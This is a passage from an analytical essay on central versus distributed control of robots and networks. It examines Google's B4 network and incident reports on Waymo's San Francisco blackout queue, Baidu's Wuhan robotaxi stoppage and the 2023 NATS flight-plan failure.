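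A standard interface removes some of this work. VDA's specification for mobile robots, for instance, includes a factsheet in which a robot reports its dimensions, speed limits and the loads it can carry. A central controller that supports the specification can read these details, so a programmer doesn't have to enter them. Engineers still have to check that the controller's traffic rules suit the new robot.

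The evidence weakly favours distributed control for adding new types of agent. It comes mainly from one laboratory cell, and a modular central controller with a standard interface might have done just as well.

Commercial practice is harder to interpret. *Automated Guided Vehicle Systems, State-Of-The-Art Control Algorithms and Techniques* (De Ryck, Versteyhe and Debrouwere) reports that almost all driverless vehicle systems in use, and those on offer from global manufacturers, had some form of central control. It also reports a trend towards decentralised systems, partly for flexibility. *Research on Decentralized Control Strategies for Automated Vehicle-based In-house Transport Systems* (Schmidt, Reith and colleagues, 2020) explains that assigning jobs, choosing routes and deciding where to send empty vehicles often become complex for a central controller as fleets grow and need to adapt.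 The popularity of central control suggests that most buyers can tolerate its drawbacks, but they may seldom change their systems or may have had few decentralised products to choose from.

### More robots of the same type

Duffie's heterarchical system made it easy to add another identical machine. According to So, each part had its own program, which held a record of the processing the part needed. If a part needed milling, its program broadcast a request, and the milling machines that were free replied. The program reserved one, then found a robot in the same way to carry the part there. A second milling machine could join by answering the broadcasts. Nobody had to edit the parts' programs, because they contained no fixed list of machines.

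A central controller can be just as easy to extend if it keeps its list of agents separate from the program that chooses between them. The master of Google's file system built its record of where data was stored by polling the storage machines. Google Cloud can automatically add and remove machines in a Kubernetes cluster of up to 15,000. De Florio's objection is therefore wrong as a general claim about identical agents.

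The controller still needs enough capacity for the new robot. Delays rise steeply as the controller nears its limit, so the last few robots could force the operator to buy a faster one, even though adding each robot takes only a new entry in the list.

Removing an agent is also a form of reconfiguration, and it often happens without warning. Ljasenko (2019), in *Self-Organisation of Mobile Robots in Large Structure Assembly Using Multi-Agent Systems*, tested how two models dealt with a broken robot, a scrapped product and a rush order. In the partly centralised model, a shared software agent called a blackboard helped build the schedule, using priorities that changed as products waited. In the decentralised model, the products' software agents bid for robots without a blackboard.

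Each model was better in some scenarios, with the usual strengths and weaknesses of its type. But just 5% spare capacity made a sophisticated model of either kind largely unnecessary. Better scheduling became valuable when spare capacity approached zero, or when there was more work than the robots could do. If this also held in the warehouse, a company that needed 100 robots might cope with breakdowns more easily by buying five extra than by replacing its control system.

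Ljasenko also compared mobile robots with machines fixed in place. Fixed machines had the advantage when production was steady, because they spent little or no time moving and working out their position. Mobile robots became preferable as disruptions and changes in production grew more frequent. Much of a factory's flexibility can therefore come from its equipment, regardless of how decisions are made.

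So's simulation of driverless vehicles compared central, hierarchical and heterarchical control on two factory floors that differed in size and number of workstations. It measured throughput, job times, machine waiting times, and the time vehicles spent idle, waiting or travelling empty. For each measure, So divided the simulated operation into between 21 and 50 batches and calculated 90% confidence intervals for the differences between the three forms of control. This design can show how well each form runs a small or a large factory, but not how much work it would take to turn the small factory into the large one, although So argues that designers should choose a form of control early because the choice limits later changes.

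### One program for many switches

The strongest case that central control makes change easier comes from computer networks. In a conventional network, each switch or router runs its own control program, exchanges information with its neighbours and works out where to send traffic. To keep large backups off a busy link, engineers may have to adjust the settings on many devices and predict how they will interact.

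In software-defined networking, switches follow tables of simple rules, such as "send traffic for this address through port 4". A central program calculates the tables and installs them on the switches. Engineers can edit that program to change how the whole network handles backups.

In 2013 Google described B4, the private network that connects its data centres. A central program divided traffic among several paths by priority. It could run some links at nearly 100% of capacity, and links averaged about 70% over long periods, compared with 30% to 40% in typical networks of this kind. If something went wrong, Google could switch the program off and return to ordinary shortest-path routing.

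The higher link use shows the value of planning routes centrally, but not how much work the change took. Google also had unusual advantages, because it controlled the applications at both ends of the network and could delay less urgent traffic. Its later release schedule is more relevant to reconfiguration. In 2021, Google reported that it released new versions of Orion, the control software for its networks, every two weeks. It did not run a matching network with conventional control for comparison.

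Google's B4 network also divided control among several computers. A central traffic program chose the routes, and replicated controllers below it at each site put those choices into effect.

The 2013 account also describes a serious outage that a new switch helped cause. While Google was moving half of the switching hardware at its largest site, someone accidentally gave a new switch the same identification number as an existing one. The two switches sent out conflicting descriptions of the network, which set off a flood of further messages. These congested the connection between the controllers and the switches, delaying routine signals so much that switches treated working links as broken. Even a new agent of a familiar type can cause trouble if the system doesn't check its details before letting it join.

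When the controller changes a rule, the switches also don't all change at the same instant. A packet of data might meet an old rule at one switch and a new rule at the next, and go round in a circle. To prevent this, the controller can install the new rules alongside the old ones, under a new version number. Once every switch has both sets, the switches at the edge of the network start labelling incoming packets with the new number. Each packet then follows a single set of rules all the way, but the switches need enough memory to hold both sets.

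The same problem would arise in a warehouse where every robot had its own copy of the right-of-way rules. Halfway through an update of 100 robots, 50 would have the new rules and 50 the old, so the two robots would have different rules in 2,500 of the 4,950 possible pairs. A controller that issues every permission to enter a crossing could change the rules between one command and the next, once the robots had used the permissions they already held.

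Central control therefore has the advantage when a rule has to change for every robot. But a faulty rule can affect all 100 robots at once, whereas an update that reaches a few robots at a time might reveal the mistake early. A central controller can reduce this risk by applying the new rule in one zone of the warehouse first.

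## Incident reports: robotaxi fleets and an air traffic system

Three incidents between 2023 and 2026 each brought many vehicles or flights to a halt in a single day. In San Francisco, robotaxis queued for human advice during a blackout. In Britain, a single flight plan shut down an air traffic system and its backup. In the Chinese city of Wuhan, at least 100 robotaxis stopped, and the cause is still not public.

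### A blackout and a queue for advice

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its robotaxis spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm.

The cars' software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. The car usually crosses by itself, but sometimes the software sends a request to a remote human assistant to check that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the answer.

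This worked without notable trouble from around noon, when the first lights failed, until about 5 pm, when requests rose far above their usual level and answers took longer. Waymo doesn't explain the timing, though darkness and evening traffic are possible reasons. Some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo had been recalling some cars since about 3 pm because its own buildings had lost power too. At about 5:55 pm it suspended the service and hurried to park its cars or call them back to the depot. Service resumed the next day, except in places that still had no electricity.

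During those 11 hours the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, at most 63, people had to retrieve it. The queue for advice caused only some of the stops. Waymo also mentions heavy traffic, erratic drivers and cars waiting behind another stationary vehicle. If that vehicle was a robotaxi waiting for an answer, the queue was still an indirect cause.

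Waymo's filing doesn't divide the stops by cause, count the requests, or give the durations the commission had asked for. It also has no figure for an ordinary day, so it's impossible to calculate how many of the 1,593 stops the blackout added. Waymo's earlier account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Even if every long stop had been at one of those junctions, more than three-quarters of the crossings would have involved no long stop.

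Accounts of the harm also differ. Fortune (2026) reports that the stopped cars impeded emergency vehicles. Waymo declined to speculate about what the emergency services had experienced, but knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand. Both accounts could be accurate, since a car can delay a fire engine even if nobody has to move it.

### Congestion among cars that drive themselves

In February 2026, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They answer requests, and the car's software can reject their advice. They don't drive the cars or watch them continuously.

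Waymo's fleet is therefore not centralised in De Florio's sense, because each car makes its own driving decisions. But one group of people handles the cases that the cars can't settle. During the blackout, hundreds of cars faced the same unusual situation in the same few hours, much like the warehouse robots that refer every case to the controller when the lights fail.

For example, if each answer took 30 seconds, 70 assistants could give 140 answers a minute. Suppose that 829 cars each reached a dark junction once a minute. If the software sent a request at one junction in ten, the assistants would receive 83 requests a minute, which they could easily handle. If it sent one at every second junction, they would receive about 415, nearly three times their capacity. Waymo hasn't published the real rates, and the assistants would also have had to help cars in other cities.

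The order in which assistants answer requests can also matter. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. If three cars are stuck in a line, answering the third doesn't help until the first has moved. Before Waymo had explained the incident, Smith suggested that poor handling of the queue could make delays escalate beyond what a shortage of assistants would cause. He thought this might be hard to fix if the system treated each car as independent. This is an argument for more central control, because whoever chooses the next request needs information about the whole jam.

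Smith also considered what would have happened if the power cut had disabled the wireless network. The cars would have needed more help than usual and been unable to get any.

Waymo can now mark an area as having a blackout, which gives every car there more context and makes its software less likely to request confirmation. It has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, so that staff can respond sooner. Marking an area relies on central information, since one entry helps hundreds of cars. However, it only addresses blackouts, and a flood or an earthquake might produce other kinds of requests.

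Fewer requests also mean fewer human checks, although those checks can be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The companies that Markey's office questioned had all claimed that their software would ignore dangerous advice.

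### The stoppage in Wuhan

At 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan began to receive calls about robotaxis blocking the roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu. At least 100 cars were affected, according to a traffic officer in a video cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Nobody was injured. Some passengers spent nearly two hours in the cars. They could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic.

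The police statement blamed a "system failure", a term too broad to identify the cause. One passenger told Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, that a recorded voice in the car had mentioned a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central computers than suffered a fault in their driving software. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news article published 100 days later, attributes the outage to a lost connection but cites no source.

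A lost connection would explain why so many cars stopped at about the same time, if their software responded by stopping them. But the underlying fault could have been in the mobile network, in Baidu's computers or in a program that all the cars shared. Only a fault in Baidu's computers would clearly be the failure of a central controller. The whole fleet may not have stopped. An automatically generated summary of Caixin Global's article puts the Wuhan fleet at over 1,000 cars in late 2024, but no source reports how many were on the road that evening.

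On 2 April, Wuhan's transport bureau promised to publish the results of its investigation. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in September that Baidu had still not disclosed what went wrong or what it had changed. No official finding on the cause appears to have been published by late November. The Wuhan stoppage is therefore good evidence that many robotaxis can stop together, but much weaker evidence about central control.

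The authorities acted without waiting for a public explanation of the outage. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, describes a meeting in April at which three national agencies told cities with robotaxis to review their own operations. The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports* says that China also stopped issuing new permits, which prevented companies from adding cars or expanding into new cities, though Reuters could not immediately verify the suspension. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review* reports that some cities later resumed granting permits.

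In June, officials also finished drafting a mandatory national standard for automated driving. According to 凤凰网, a car must be able to control itself sensibly when its connection is unstable or remote help fails, and may not leave the problem to a remote assistant. This would address a lost connection wherever the fault began, and would also have helped in San Francisco, where the cars stayed connected but the answers came late.

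Some Wuhan residents could book rides again in August, mostly in outlying districts. In November, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), local authorities said the cars in one of those districts were being road-tested to prepare for a staged return to commercial service.

### One flight plan, two identical systems

The best-documented of the three incidents happened in Britain on 28 August 2023, a public holiday and one of the busiest travel days of the year. An independent panel reconstructed it in the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), published by the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which regulates British aviation. NATS runs the country's air traffic control.

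Airlines file a plan for each flight. The European agency Eurocontrol adds more waypoints (named positions along the route) and sends the plan to NATS, where a computer works out which part of the route lies in UK airspace and prepares the details for air traffic controllers. At 8:32 am the computer received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

The computer found the point where the flight would enter UK airspace, then searched for the exit. A waypoint counted as the exit only if the airline's original plan also contained it. Two candidates failed this test because Eurocontrol had added them. The next was DVL, the code for Deauville in northern France. The original plan also contained DVL, but there it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The computer therefore calculated that the flight would leave UK airspace long before it entered.

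Its program was designed to shut down in such a case so that no corrupt data could reach the controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan, made the same calculation and shut down too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds. The backup had its own room, power supply and data feed, which protected it against many hardware faults, but it ran the same software, so this was a common-cause failure. A third identical copy would have shut down as well.

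Restarting the flight-plan computer didn't help, because the system that delivered the plans kept each one at the front of its queue until the computer confirmed that it had processed the plan. Whenever engineers restored the connection, the same plan arrived again and shut the computer down. Guo and colleagues' general warning about faulty recovery applies well here, since each part was working as its designers intended.

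### How Britain kept some flights moving

The air traffic controllers could still direct aircraft, but they had lost their automatic supply of flight plans. They could instead use the national system's routine store of plans for the next four hours, and staff could enter changes by hand. However, the stored plans went out of date as flights changed their routes and times, and staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour, compared with the usual 800 at busy times.

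NATS asked Eurocontrol to limit flights at 10:43, and Eurocontrol notified airlines two minutes later. UK airspace could accept 360 flights an hour from 11:00, 60 from 12:30 and 30 from 13:00. Eurocontrol could act quickly because it controls departure times across most of Europe, so one central system limited the danger from another's failure. The panel found no reports of safety incidents resulting directly from the failure.

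Even so, the CAA estimated that more than 700,000 passengers had flights cancelled or delayed, including about 300,000 whose flights were cancelled. The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. NATS noted in its own investigation that about 75% of planned flights operated that day. However, the cancellations left passengers waiting for replacement flights for the rest of the week.

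Much of the delay in recovery came from how NATS organised its engineers. The on-call specialist tried to fix the fault remotely, then took an hour and a half to reach the site. NATS contacted a more expert engineer only at 11:53 and the software's manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, at 12:39. The manufacturer worked out how to isolate the plan within about 20 minutes, and automatic processing resumed at 14:27. If NATS had contacted the manufacturer at 9:06, when it first called its specialist, and the fix had taken just as long, automatic processing would have resumed at 10:54, six minutes before the first restrictions. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the engineers' earlier work had helped the manufacturer rule out other causes.

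NATS estimated that it would need about 200 extra staff, at £10.75 million a year, to enter flight plans by hand at 80% of the computer's capacity during the busiest seven months. Over the almost five years since the computer entered service, that would have come to about £53 million, less than the cost of this one failure. But NATS also expected so much manual entry to cause dangerous errors, and the panel agreed that the expense wasn't justified.

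### A lost safeguard

NATS emphasises how unlikely the failure was. Only a flight plan with six particular features could cause it, and the computer had processed over 15 million plans without that combination occurring. NATS also defends the decision to shut down, because the software could not determine whether one plan or many were faulty.

The panel was not persuaded that one flight plan should be able to stop the whole system, and thought the computer should have been able to set the plan aside. The manufacturer agreed, with hindsight, that the backup should not have received a plan that had already stopped the main system. NATS had asked for software that could handle duplicate waypoint names, but the manufacturer missed this part of the design when writing the code.

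In further tests in June 2024, after the panel had finished its report, NATS discovered that the original 2018 software had contained another check, which would have sent the faulty plan to staff and let the system process the other plans. The manufacturer left this check out in 2021, when it rewrote much of the software to support a change to the airspace managed from Prestwick in Scotland. NATS hadn't known that the check existed.

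The failure thus began partly with a reconfiguration. This supports De Florio's complaint that central control is hard to change safely, although programmers can also lose a check when they rewrite decentralised software. Both NATS and the panel had examined the failure for months without learning about the missing safeguard, which shows that even a careful investigation can be incomplete.

### How the incidents compare

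| | San Francisco | Wuhan | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Power cut | Not established | One valid flight plan |
| Spread | Many cars' requests joined a queue for human help | At least 100 cars stopped in one evening, for unknown reasons | The same software shut down on both computers in about 20 seconds |
| Fallback | Cars waited for answers, some of them at junctions | Cars stopped, some of them in traffic | Stored plans, manual entry and limits on flights |
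| Recovery | Most service resumed the next day | Partial service after about four months | Automatic processing after six hours, but passengers waited for days |

Fortune calls the San Francisco blackout probably the closest parallel to Wuhan. Both fleets blocked roads, but the causes may have had little in common. San Francisco's problem was overload, which Waymo could reduce with fewer requests or more assistants. If Wuhan's was a lost connection, extra assistants could not have reached the cars. Reducing overload or restoring a connection would not have helped in Britain, where the air traffic computer had enough capacity and was connected.

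The British fallback was the most effective of the three, because it gave engineers about two and a half hours before NATS had to limit flights. According to NATS, storing data for longer would have helped little, because staff would soon have been unable to keep up with changes to the stored plans. A robotaxi has no such buffer when it stops at a junction where the traffic lights are out, and it blocks traffic immediately. According to Markey's office, several American companies often design their cars to pull over if they can't reach a remote assistant in time. This is better than stopping in a lane, provided the car can find a safe place without help.

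The recovery times also measure different things. British engineers had to repair a computer, whereas Baidu had to satisfy local authorities before its cars could carry passengers again. The four months in Wuhan don't show that the fault itself took longer to fix.

Only the British reports indicate how often the system worked. NATS reports that its flight-plan computer had caused no delays in almost five years before the failure. If the outage of about six hours was the only unplanned one in that time, the computer was available about 99.99% of the time, the same figure that Google reported for Borg's controller. This estimate depends on NATS's own account of its record, and availability is a poor measure of harm when an outage falls on a busy holiday, as this one did.

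For robotaxis, nobody outside the companies can make even this rough calculation. Waymo runs more than 400,000 rides a week, but doesn't publish how many of them need a remote assistant. Markey's office asked seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla, how often their remote staff intervened, and all seven refused to answer. Without that figure, regulators can't tell how close the assistants are to their limit on an ordinary day, or how large an emergency would exceed it.
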